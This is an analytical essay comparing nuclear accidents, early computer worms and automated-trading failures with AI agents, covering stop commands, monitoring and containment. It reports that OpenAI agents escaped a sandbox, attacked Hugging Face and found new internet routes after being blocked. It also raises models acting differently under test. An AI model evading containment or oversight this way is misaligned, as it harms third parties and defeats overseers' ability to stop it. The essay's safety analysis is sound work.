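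People knew about both mechanisms in advance, but not everything that mattered about them. The effect at Ignalina was small, at most about 3% of the delayed-neutron share. Its size depended on the state of the reactor, and Soviet engineers had no suitable three-dimensional models until shortly before the accident. The Soviet commission believed the designers knew about the defects but had not realized they could cause a disaster. At Babcock & Wilcox, by contrast, the engineer had described the conditions for the accident almost exactly.

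Engineers write many memoranda, and most of the dangers they describe never materialise, so anyone who studies an accident afterwards will find warnings. It would be unfair to judge the NRC only by the one it should have heeded. But the warnings about Davis-Besse described a valve that had already failed and a mistake that operators had already made. Only the reactor's power differed from the later accident. The remedy was also just a page of instructions. A regulator can reasonably postpone an expensive redesign because it doubts the risk, but it needs far less evidence to send out a letter.

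### One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years

The US government had also tried to calculate the risk. In the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 (WASH-1400), engineers broke possible accidents down into chains of smaller failures and estimated how likely each one was. According to the NRC's history of the study, officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power, wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely.

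The study predicted about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year. *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, an essay about what the case can teach people who worry about AI, notes that plants had accumulated only about 500 reactor-years when the Three Mile Island accident happened. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such accident by then was

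1 − e^(−500/20,000) ≈ 2.5%

This is a reason to doubt the estimate but doesn't refute it, since unlikely things sometimes happen early. Experts also disagreed about the study's margins of error. A review committee had called them "greatly understated". *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, cites an industry report which concluded that they were perhaps understated, but not necessarily greatly.

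The estimate looks worse against the longer record. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima in 2011. The comparison is rough because the study covered American designs, and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. But a calculation that leaves out foreign designs or tsunamis is of limited use for judging how often reactors melt down.

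The President's Commission drew a different conclusion from the same study, WASH-1400. It argued that the United States should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within the first 400 reactor-years. The two claims are compatible if the commission meant a small leak that could lead to a melted core, because such leaks are much more common than melted cores. WASH-1400 had shown that these leaks were far more likely than the huge pipe breaks the NRC made companies prepare for and could have the same consequences, but the NRC made no systematic use of these findings.

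The study therefore anticipated the route to the accident better than its headline figure suggests. This fits the NRC's later assessment that the method was good at finding unexpected weaknesses but gave realistic odds only with enough data and imaginative engineers.

Analysts can use precursors to estimate the odds of an accident without waiting for complete accidents. They estimate how likely each past event was to end in a damaged core if something else had failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten events in 500 reactor-years each had a one in ten chance of becoming a core melt. Together they count as one expected melt in 500 reactor-years, even if no core has melted. A later NRC study counted Davis-Besse as a precursor and noted that severe damage would have occurred only if the operators had left the backup valve open, as the operators at Three Mile Island did for more than two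 hours.

### Lessons for AI

Delayed neutrons make up less than 1% of the total, but they determine the speed of the chain reaction because it cannot continue without them. Human approval can likewise determine how fast an AI agent works. If the warehouse agent takes one second for each step but waits an hour for the manager's approval at one step in 150, the average step takes 25 seconds. If the agent finds a way to work without approval, the average falls to one second. A firm that measured only the share of steps taken without human help would see it rise from 99.3% to 100%, and would probably not notice that the work was now going 25 times as fast.

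The analogy has limits, because a faster agent isn't necessarily more dangerous. But it is still a reason to be careful with the last few steps that need a person, even when they look like a formality.

Much like the lamp at Three Mile Island, an AI dashboard that displays "paused" after a manager presses the pause button may show only that the command was sent. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake when they thought they had shut down a whole family of models but had not.

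The emergency stop at Chernobyl failed in an unusual reactor state, and engineers had not properly analysed how it would work in such states. Similarly, a company that tests its stop command only on an idle AI agent learns little about what would happen to an agent that has delegated half its work to other agents or is partway through moving a hospital's records. Tests should cover the situations in which people are most likely to need the command.

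The precursors are the strongest part of the comparison. At OpenAI, as at Babcock & Wilcox, some employees had seen an early form of the failure, but the people who could have acted on it did not find out. The engineers who rebuilt the package server in early July, like those who installed the lamp, repaired the part that had just failed and missed the wider problem. According to the President's Commission, years without injuries to the public had turned the belief that reactors were safe into a conviction. The developers in Bostrom's scenario also mistake a good record for proof of safety.

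Nuclear regulators also have a more useful accident scale than the ones proposed for AI. The International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl is at level 7. Three Mile Island exposed people outside the plant to very little radiation, but Wikipedia's *Three Mile Island accident* lists it at level 5, an "accident with wider consequences". It ranks so high because INES counts damage to the reactor and its safety barriers as well as harm to people. Apollo Research's score for AI incidents depends only on cost, so an agent that broke through every safeguard and then did nothing would score close to zero, whereas a scale like INES would count the broken safeguards.

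### Where the comparison fails

*The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study* gives reason to doubt that the history of reactor safety has much relevance to AI. One reason is that its predictions were numerous, small and specific to reactors. This is a good argument against applying the odds of reactor accidents to AI. The engineers of 1975 could draw on failure rates for valves and pumps, which behave much the same from one year to the next, while AI developers replace their models every few months.

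Reactor engineers also know the physics. The delayed-neutron share of uranium-235 is the same in every reactor, and engineers can measure reactivity and calculate how much time they have to respond. AI researchers can measure how well a model performs on a test, but they have no equation for calculating the score at which people would lose control of it. Chernobyl shows, though, that knowing the physics helps only if someone does the calculation, and nobody had done it for the low power at which the reactor was running.

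A reactor's test results remain valid after the inspectors leave, because a faulty valve sticks whether or not anyone is watching. This may not be true of AI systems that can tell when people are testing them, since they could behave differently during a test.

AI is easier to deal with than a nuclear reactor in some respects. Operators must keep cooling a reactor for months after they shut it down, but a model that has been switched off needs no similar care. Developers can also run the same model from the same starting point thousands of times, whereas nobody can repeat Chernobyl to find out what started the surge. Investigators of the Three Mile Island accident got much of their data from a recorder that Babcock & Wilcox had installed temporarily and never removed. An AI company can routinely record everything its agents do, although it still has to read the records.

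The biggest difference is that a reactor stays in one place. Radioactive material can drift across borders, as it did after Chernobyl, but the chain reaction cannot spread with it. The buildings at Three Mile Island held almost all the radioactive iodine that escaped from the fuel. OpenAI's agents left their sandbox and worked inside another company's computers, and a system that copied itself could run in many places at once. The history of reactors does not show how people would contain such a system.

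## Early computer worms as a comparison

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another over a network without human help. Unlike a chain reaction, it can leave the place where its makers started it, so it is a closer comparison for an AI system that spreads. Two early worms got out of control. The first was in a laboratory and its makers could stop it, but the second was on the open internet and its maker could not.

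### The worm at Xerox PARC

Around 1980, Shoch and Hupp wrote worms to do useful work at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where more than 100 Alto computers shared a network and many stood idle at night. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes a program made up of segments, each on a different machine. To add a segment, an existing one queried machines in turn until it found an idle one, which then restarted and loaded a copy. One worm displayed a cartoon on screens around the building, and another made wake-up calls by telephone.

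One night the researchers left a small worm running as a test. By morning dozens of machines had crashed, and whenever somebody restarted one, the worm reloaded itself and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspect that a copy was corrupted on its way between machines. It could no longer create a working segment, so it kept trying new machines and crashing them. Nobody could tell which machines were still running the worm, and some of them were in locked rooms.

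The researchers had built in an emergency stop because of what they call "an ill-formed but very real concern". They sent a message over the network that ordered every segment to stop, and all of them did. But this left 100 dead machines, and since nobody could restart a crashed Alto over the network, someone had to walk to each one. The researchers may also have been lucky, because the stop message would not have worked if the corruption had damaged the part of the program that responded to it.

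A worm could also grow too large without any corrupted copy. Shoch and Hupp describe a two-segment worm whose segments sit at opposite ends of a network cable. If someone disconnects the cable in the middle, each segment treats the other as lost and starts a replacement. When the cable is reconnected, the worm has four segments, although each copy has run exactly as written. The researchers added more checks and a separate "worm watcher", a program that could shrink or shut down any worm above a certain size. After that, their worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month.

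### One copy in seven

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student at Cornell University, released his worm on 2 November 1988. The internet then connected about 60,000 computers, most of them at universities, companies and government laboratories. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit Court of Appeals upheld his conviction and found that he had wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. The worm entered machines through flaws in common software and through weak passwords. Morris meant it to use little computing time and attract no attention.

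Morris knew that several copies of the worm on one machine would slow it down and eventually crash it, so he made each arriving worm check whether the machine already had a copy. But he worried that administrators would keep the worm out by programming their machines to answer "yes" falsely. He programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time the answer was "yes".

Some invented numbers show what this exception does. Suppose that each copy reaches two machines an hour. While nearly all machines are clean, every visit produces a new copy, and the total doubles every 21 minutes. Once every machine has a copy, a worm without the exception would stop multiplying. With the exception, one visit in seven still adds a copy, so after another *t* hours

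copies per machine = e^(2t/7)

That makes about four copies on each machine after five hours, 17 after ten and 73 after fifteen. The exception increases the doubling time to nearly two and a half hours, but it also removes the limit on the number of copies.

Morris had expected shutdowns to remove the surplus copies, since shutting a machine down killed the worm on it. According to the Second Circuit, machines were typically shut down every week or two. On the same invented numbers, however, a copy that survived for ten days would make 480 visits and leave about 69 further copies. To stop the worm from accumulating, Morris would have had to apply his exception to fewer than one visit in 480.

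Real growth must have flattened sooner, because every copy runs more slowly on an overloaded machine. But overload also weakened the check for existing copies. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) reports the findings of a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that analyzed the program. On a busy machine the check could time out, and the new copy then stayed. Copies that arrived within seconds of each other could also fail to detect one another. Even a copy that was due to quit carried out a round of attacks first. The one-in-seven ratio was therefore only part of the error, though it is the only part mentioned in the court's account.

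Eichin and Rochlis point out that people noticed the worm because of this overload. The faulty check, which caused most of the harm, therefore also shortened the recognition delay. If it had worked, the worm might have spread to many of the same machines and stayed there for days or weeks before anyone looked for it.

### The warning

Cornell's mail logs show the worm starting, or undergoing a last test, at 5:02 p.m. Eastern time. Morris said he released it at about eight. In the Los Angeles Times' *Student Tells How 'Worm' Went Wild* (1990), an Associated Press report on his trial, he says he then went out to dinner. When he came back about three hours later, he noticed that Cornell's computer was responding slowly. By about that time the worm had reached Stanford, the University of Maryland and Berkeley.

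So Morris knew that something was wrong within six hours, even counting from the earlier start time, whereas OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. But he could not stop the worm. "I couldn't control it," he told the jury. He considered sending a second worm to hunt down the first, but decided against it after seeing how unpredictable the first one was. Shoch and Hupp describe a precedent from the early 1970s, when a program called Reaper moved through the Arpanet, the internet's predecessor, and removed copies of another program called Creeper.

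Morris called two friends at Harvard, Andrew Sudduth and Paul Graham. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Virus Jury to Hear Key Accounts* (1988), he first told them that the program was on its way, then called back two hours later, distraught, and asked Sudduth to warn the whole country. At 3:34 a.m., Sudduth posted an anonymous message to a mailing list for network specialists, listing three steps that would block the worm.

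One of Sudduth's steps dealt with a flaw that, as far as Eichin and Rochlis know, nobody fighting the worm had yet identified. A programmer at Berkeley found the flaw at around eight that morning, but his email about it went unread until the crisis was over. The MIT team worked it out at about six in the evening, more than fourteen hours after Sudduth had described it.

His message was stuck at a mail relay. The Second Circuit blames a clogged network, but *A Tour of the Worm* reports that the relay's operators had shut it down to fight the worm. Eichin and Rochlis give the delay as 20 hours, but the routing record they print shows nearly 47 hours, and *A Tour of the Worm* also gives almost two days. By the time the message arrived, most sites had removed the worm.

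Like the relay's operators, many administrators had switched off email because the worm was using it. But the worm had other ways in, and people were using email to send each other the remedy. At 3:10 that morning, the MIT Media Lab announced that its outside mail would stay off until somebody worked out how to kill the worm and how to tell everyone without using email. Some of the people fighting the worm resorted to the telephone.

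*Harvard Had First Chance To Stop Damaging 'Virus'* (Sunder, 1988) reports that Sudduth later said he had warned only Harvard, because he did not know how large the problem was. That is hard to reconcile with the anonymous message, which on 5 November he had publicly admitted writing. He may have sent two warnings and mentioned only one.

### Six thousand machines

GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, states that the Morris worm "reportedly" infected up to 6,000 computers. Newspapers repeated the figure, usually without that qualifier. Graham wrote in 2005 that he was present when the figure was invented. He said someone had guessed that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected a tenth of them.

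GAO found that nobody was responsible for managing the internet as a whole, so no central body could have counted the infected machines. The worm also deleted its own program file while it was running, so it usually left little behind once it had stopped. According to one message from Stanford, the worm had reached most of the university's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If that was right, Stanford alone would account for at least a fifth of the estimated 6,000, so either the message or the estimate is doubtful. The estimate is good enough to show that thousands of machines were affected, but not to calculate how fast the worm spread.

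The damage was mostly lost time. The Second Circuit cites costs of $200 to more than $53,000 per site. GAO found no permanent damage but warned that a few changes to the program could have caused a great deal. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The court held that the prosecution had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers, not that he meant to harm them, so losing control of the program was no defence.

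### The logistic model

Researchers had much better data for two worms of the early 2000s, Code Red and Slammer, because both tried internet addresses at random and many of their attempts reached networks that recorded them. A standard description of such a worm is the logistic model, which biologists also use for populations with limited room:

dN/dt = r · N · (1 − N/K)

Here *N* is the number of infected machines, *K* is the number the worm can infect, and *r* is the rate at which one copy finds new machines to infect at the start. The factor in brackets is the share of the *K* machines that are still clean. While *N* is small, this factor is close to 1 and *N* doubles every 0.693/*r*. As clean machines run out, more attempts reach machines that are already infected. Growth is fastest when half of the *K* machines are infected, and then it slows.

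Starting from N₀ machines, the worm reaches half of its possible victims after

t = ln((K − N₀)/N₀) / r

Code Red infected about 360,000 machines in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001. The number of infected machines at first doubled about every 37 minutes. Slammer appeared on 25 January 2003 and infected at least 75,000 machines, at first doubling that number about every 8.5 seconds.

| | Code Red | Slammer |
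|---|---|---|
| Early doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Machines infected (*K*) | 360,000 | 75,000 |
| From the first machine to half of *K*, in the model | 11.4 hours | 2.3 minutes |
| From 1,000 machines to half of *K*, in the model | 5.2 hours | 53 seconds |

The model also gives the highest rate of new infections, r·K/4, which for Code Red is about 1,700 machines a minute. Granneman, in *Windows Metafile vulnerability*, quotes a security essay that puts the observed rate at 2,000 a minute. That is a close match for such a simple equation. The model is less accurate for Slammer, which took about ten minutes to reach 90% of its victims when the equation predicts less than three. Slammer sent so much traffic that it clogged the networks it was spreading through, which slowed it down.

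Suppose an alarm sounds when 1,000 machines are infected, and engineers need half an hour to understand it, agree on a response and carry it out. Code Red would have reached about 1,750 machines in that time, and the engineers could still have protected most of the rest. Slammer would have finished spreading before they agreed on a response. Even a response within one minute would have come after Slammer had infected half of the vulnerable machines.

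Only measures taken beforehand could have helped. A patch for the flaw Slammer exploited had been available for six months. Because the worm tried addresses at random, halving the number of vulnerable machines would have halved the rate at which it found them. The doubling time would then have been 17 seconds, still too fast for people to respond, but half as many machines would have needed repair.

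### What people had foreseen

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce. It would follow a description of itself to build a copy, then duplicate the description for the copy to use. His work showed that self-copying machines were possible, but gave no guidance on how to limit their number.

In John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), the hero releases a "tapeworm" into a computer network, and an official admits that nobody can kill it without demolishing the network. Shoch and Hupp quote the scene at the start of their section on control. They thought such a program was well beyond what anyone could then build, but they took the problem seriously enough to include their stop message.

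Their accident was public knowledge long before 1988. A summary of the work, *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1980), had circulated among internet researchers, and the full paper described controlling a worm's growth as the biggest problem in managing one. In December 1987, an electronic Christmas card that forwarded itself had brought down IBM's worldwide network. Several people had also told the programmers responsible about one of the flaws that Morris later used, but the next version of the software still contained it.

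By the autumn of 1988, the general danger was well known. Morris had even foreseen the particular failure, because he included a check to prevent machines from filling up with copies, but he misjudged how fast the copies would accumulate. The tests visible in Cornell's logs began on 19 October and concerned one of the worm's ways into a machine. Even a trial of the whole worm on a handful of computers could hardly have revealed the problem, since the number of repeat visits depended on how the worm behaved across a whole network.

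Shoch and Hupp had no better forecast than Morris, but they had a vague worry and a simple precaution, a stop command, that covered many possible failures, including one they never fully explained. Morris could not easily have taken the same precaution. He wanted a worm that other people would find hard to kill, and administrators who discovered a stop command could have used it. Guarding against that also left him without a way to stop the worm himself.

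### Worms and AI agents

The errors behind both accidents could occur in a system of AI agents. Suppose the warehouse agent delegates work to several helper agents and starts a replacement whenever one fails to report. If a network fault cuts off all the helpers for ten minutes, the agent replaces them all. When the connection returns, the firm has two sets of helpers, and both may order the same mixers. The divided worm at PARC involved the same kind of failure, which can happen without misalignment or a very capable model.

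The makers of an agent that can start or recruit other agents need a stop command that reaches all of them. They also need a way to warn people that does not depend on the affected systems. In 1988 the defenders closed the channel that carried the fix. A company that coordinates its response to a runaway agent over an email system the agent can access could likewise have to choose between shutting that system down and leaving it open to the agent.

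Slammer's speed is a poor guide to how fast an AI model could copy itself, because the worm was tiny and a large model takes far longer to transfer, even to a machine with suitable chips. But agents can spread an activity without copying any model. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were already running, so the activity could spread only as fast as they exchanged messages.

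The comparison is weakest in that the worm's behaviour was fixed. By the morning of 4 November, less than two days after the release, teams at MIT and Berkeley had decompiled the program into code they could read. They soon found that it did not destroy data or leave anything behind to cause damage later. Nobody can list what an AI agent will do by reading its model's weights in this way.

Morris's worm also missed obvious opportunities. Eichin and Rochlis note that when an attack designed for one type of computer failed on another, the worm did not switch to a suitable attack, and that it never looked for administrators' accounts. Administrators could protect their computers from it by closing the few holes it used. At OpenAI, by contrast, engineers blocked the route that agents had taken to the internet, but agents reached the internet again within about a day of the test resuming.

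An AI agent could in principle be safer than a worm because it is flexible enough to follow an instruction to stay within limits, or to stop when it notices that it is overloading a machine. The agents in OpenAI's test could presumably have noticed the overload, but they still crashed the server they depended on.

Flexibility also makes the logistic model less reliable for forecasting. The model treats *r* and *K* as constants, which is reasonable for a program that always uses the same few flaws. An agent that discovered a new flaw while spreading would increase *K*, and one that learned to choose its targets better would increase *r*. Engineers could measure both on the first day and calculate when growth should level off, but by that time the agent might have found another hundred thousand machines to infect.

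## Automated trading failures and the limits of historical comparison

The Slammer worm spread faster than its victims could respond. Trading firms deliberately run software that acts faster than they can, because speed earns them money. They also have the authority and a strong incentive to switch it off when it goes wrong. This makes them the closest historical parallel to a company that loses control of its own AI agents.

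### Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller orders for the exchanges. In the 45 minutes after the market opened on 1 August, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and traded more than 397 million shares, nearly all of them by mistake. Knight lost over $460 million and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

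The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, later reconstructed what had happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied. According to the order, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. A counter made Power Peg stop sending orders once it had bought or sold everything the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not test Power Peg again. If the old code had run after that, it would have kept sending orders indefinitely.

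In late July 2012 Knight installed new code and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. On that server, the setting still started Power Peg.

The first warning came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before trading opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

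As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these came from. The monitoring tool lagged under the heavy volume and did not display the account's $2 million limit, which nothing enforced automatically. By the end, Knight had a net holding of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in 74 others. The combined position grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes, so an automatic stop at the account's limit could have acted within about a second.

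Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its engineers looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Reverting is a sensible first step when a new version seems to fail, but here the fault was in the old version, so orders that reached those seven servers started Power Peg there too.

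A rule the SEC adopted in November 2010 already required brokers to have the missing safeguard, controls that would block orders above a pre-set financial limit. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule after listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked, but they had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

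### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then rebounded within minutes. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value. The standard explanation comes from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

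On their account, a mutual fund used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against market losses. Investors were already nervous about the European debt crisis. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They soon resold them, often to each other because there were few other buyers, and trading volume rose. The fund's program then sold faster, because it was set to sell more whenever volume rose. The fall in prices then spread from futures to individual shares.

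A simple model with invented numbers shows how such a loop can run away. Suppose the program sells a tenth of the previous minute's volume, each contract it sells changes hands *k* times within a minute, and all other trading amounts to *B* contracts a minute. Volume then settles at

V = B / (1 − 0.1·k)

If each contract changes hands five times, volume doubles, and at eight times it rises fivefold. At ten or more, volume never settles. The program is the same in each case, and its owner could not have found the danger by testing it in isolation.

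At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange CME stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets explains that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not execute them. The E-Mini reached its lowest price of the day as trading stopped, and the market recovered soon afterwards.

The pause may well have caused the recovery, since it gave buyers time to place orders and interrupted a chain of automatic sales. But pauses occur only when the market is in an extreme state, which often passes without help, so a single crash cannot show how much of the recovery was due to the pause.

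The cause of the crash is also less certain than the cause of Knight's loss. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that the findings did not convince everyone in the business, and the two commissions expressed no view on their staff's conclusions. Chilton had argued earlier, in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, that several factors were responsible. He still wanted more "deep breath mechanisms" (brief trading halts), a remedy one can support without knowing exactly what started the fall.

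### What an analogy can prove

Drawing conclusions about AI agents from these events is an argument by analogy. If two things are alike in some known respects and one has a further feature, the other may have it too. Having many similarities does not make such an argument strong unless they are relevant to the further feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from 1785, when the philosopher Thomas Reid suggested that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Reid had not shown that these features make the Earth habitable.

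A similarity can even weaken an argument from analogy. Mars today is frozen, like the Antarctic lakes where microbes live, but cold makes life harder. Life is therefore more likely to have existed on the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, even though the planet resembled Antarctica less then.

The philosopher Mary Hesse required an argument from analogy to have a causal link between the shared features and the conclusion. *Norton’s material theory of analogy* (Bartha 2020) is somewhat more permissive. It requires a clear connection in the known case between certain features and the outcome. For an accident, this connection will normally be causal, though Paul Bartha also accepts logical and statistical connections. The new case must have at least one of the features essential to that connection, and none of them may be known to be absent. Bartha calls a known absence a critical disanalogy.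 An argument that passes these tests shows that its conclusion is a serious possibility and deserves investigation, but not that it is probable.

Knight's accident is good evidence that a company risks fast-growing losses if its AI agents can make payments faster than anyone can investigate them, with no automatic limit. Knight's losses grew because SMARS made about 1,500 trades a second while people looked for the fault, and nothing stopped it. The comparison holds on this point even though SMARS contained no AI, because the software's lack of intelligence played no part in how the losses grew.

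The same accident gives weaker support for automatic limits as a remedy. A limit would have stopped SMARS because SMARS could not look for a way around it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did get around a restriction, finding a new route to the internet after engineers had blocked the old one. An agent that reaches a spending limit might likewise find an account without one. Companies should still set such limits, but Knight's accident is no evidence that they would hold against a capable agent.

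Another philosopher, John Norton, is stricter than Bartha. He holds that an analogy needs a fact that covers both cases, such as the laws of optics that let Galileo infer mountains on the moon from the way sunlight strikes mountains on Earth. Bartha objects that people often discover the general fact only after the analogy has led them to it. The argument about speed passes even Norton's test, because a simple relation covers trading programs and AI agents alike:

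harm ≈ harm per minute × minutes until the stop takes effect

The Knight Capital failure is mainly evidence of how long people can take to stop a system when they have not decided beforehand who should stop it and when. This point hardly depends on the analogy with AI.

### The three histories side by side

The table compares nuclear accidents, worms and trading failures with the attack on Hugging Face. Adaptive opposition means a system changes its behaviour to get round the people trying to stop it.

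| | Nuclear accidents | Computer worms | Trading failures | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours at Three Mile Island; seconds at Chernobyl | Hours for Morris's worm; minutes for Slammer | 45 minutes at Knight; minutes in the flash crash | Under 13 hours to gain administrator access |
| Visibility | Many alarms at Three Mile Island, few useful readings at Chernobyl | Overload soon gave them away | Obvious at once, but the cause was not | Signals that nobody connected in time |
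| Reversibility | Destroyed reactors | People could clean the machines but not recover lost time | Share prices recovered; Knight's money did not come back | Hugging Face locked the agents out |
| Adaptive opposition | None | None from the programs, though Morris had planned for defences | None | Agents found new routes out of the sandbox |
| Prior knowledge of the mechanism | Engineers had described it | Researchers had published an earlier accident | CME had a safeguard ready; Knight had not tested its old code | Some OpenAI employees had seen an early form |

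Each of the three histories includes a failure that was too fast for people to stop. Nobody could have intervened in the last seconds at Chernobyl or in the minutes the Slammer worm took to spread, and in the flash crash an automatic safeguard acted before anyone had to. Only measures taken beforehand can help in such cases. The same argument applies to AI agents, but only to those whose actions do harm quickly.

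In all three cases, people also made matters worse because they misunderstood the state of the system. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the pumps that were cooling the core. In 1988, administrators shut down the email that was carrying the remedy for the worm, and Knight's engineers removed the code that worked. These people were competent and had some correct information, but they acted on a wrong explanation of it. A company can reduce this danger by choosing in advance a safe state that it can put the system into without first diagnosing the problem. For Knight, that would have meant disconnecting SMARS from the market. Choosing a safe state for an AI agent is harder when stopping it halfway through a task could also do harm.

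The flash crash is the only basis for the idea that a short pause lets a system recover. A market contains people who want to buy when prices are low, and a pause gives them time to do it. A reactor losing its cooling water has nothing comparable to these buyers, and a worm would resume spreading after a five-second pause. Pausing an AI agent is therefore useful only if a person or another safeguard intervenes during the pause.

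Chernobyl is the only one of these cases in which an emergency stop helped cause the disaster. Knight's engineers made the failure worse while trying to repair it, and the stop message at Xerox PARC worked as intended. One case is reason enough to test stop commands, but not enough to estimate how often they fail dangerously.

The reactors, the worms and SMARS did not adapt when people tried to stop them, so none of the three provides evidence about systems that do. This difference is the one most likely to mislead someone who applies a remedy from these cases to AI. Fraud and espionage, where people respond to each new defence, might be better comparisons for adaptive opposition, although a human opponent, unlike an AI system, cannot work as a thousand copies at once.

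### Failures that nobody remembers

People remember these accidents because they were large, so they are not a random sample of failures. Knight had a smaller failure in October 2011, ten months before its major loss. After a weekend test of its recovery plans, one trading desk mistakenly kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted the hours of the desk's system, changed it to stop quoting prices after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. It did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

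Few people would know of this smaller accident if the SEC had not investigated the larger one. The order also mentions mistaken trades at the same desk in 2012, but gives no details. Other firms presumably had similar failures, and some may have responded much better than Knight, but a firm that catches an error in time has little reason to publish it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can distort the record. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 failures are slow and 100 are fast. People contain 95% of the slow ones but only 20% of the fast ones, and historians record only the failures that people do not contain. The record holds 45 slow failures and 80 fast ones, so 64% of recorded failures are fast, compared with 10% of all failures.

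The same problem affects what people conclude from ignored warnings. Knight's staff did not act on 97 emails, but judging how much the emails should have worried them requires counting the mornings when similar messages arrived and nothing happened. If there were hundreds, ignoring the emails was a reasonable habit, and the firm's mistake was to send an important warning in a form that people had learned to ignore.

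Selection bias does much less damage to conclusions about what can happen than to conclusions about how often it happens. Knight's accident proves that a repair can spread a fault to seven more servers, but it can't show what share of software failures end that way. Because no one would be left to record a failure that killed everyone, even the absence of past examples tells us little about the worst outcomes.

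Nuclear regulators partly correct for selection bias by recording precursors, such as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, as well as accidents. A register of contained AI failures would help in the same way, especially if it recorded how people contained them. Comparing companies would still be difficult, because a developer that monitored its agents closely would report more failures than one that rarely checked them.

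## Criteria for a turning point in AI-caused harm

Most AI failures change nothing outside the firm where they happen, but a few are turning points, after which institutions, practice or beliefs about a technology change lastingly. Even a complete register of failures would not show which ones were turning points. When OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Yoshua Bengio said the episode should serve as a "wake-up call", WTOP reported. He was expressing a hope about how people would respond, which does not establish whether they have.

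### Five criteria

A turning point in AI-caused harm might have to meet five criteria:

1. The harm results from the system's own actions and not only from a person misusing it.
2. The harm is large.
3. The harm is of a new kind.
4. People widely agree on what happened.
5. Institutions or practice change lastingly afterwards.

The first criterion excludes crimes in which AI is only a tool. If a thief tells an agent to empty someone's bank account and it does so, the agent has worked as the thief intended. A harm meets the criterion only if nobody asked for the harmful act or expected it, and two harms in the same incident can differ in this respect. Robert Morris meant his 1988 worm to enter other people's computers but not to overload them.

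An event can be a turning point without causing harm on a large scale. The accident at Three Mile Island caused no proven deaths, but it led the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to demand better operator training, clearer control-room instruments and stronger emergency plans. By the end of 1979 the power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which still sends teams of experts to inspect American plants.

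The Morris worm destroyed no data, but within weeks the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded a Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University so that administrators would have one place to report an attack and get advice. Governments and companies elsewhere copied the idea, and in 1990 several such teams formed an international association.

A large harm can also lead to very little change. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plant in the Urals, and the authorities eventually moved more than 10,000 people out of the area. The accident is rated level 6 on the International Nuclear Event Scale, one level above Three Mile Island. But the Soviet government did not acknowledge it until 1989, so regulators elsewhere had little information to learn from.

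A turning point doesn't have to be novel either. Three Mile Island was one, even though a valve had stuck open in the same way at Davis-Besse eighteen months earlier. The Davis-Besse failure was more novel but changed almost nothing.

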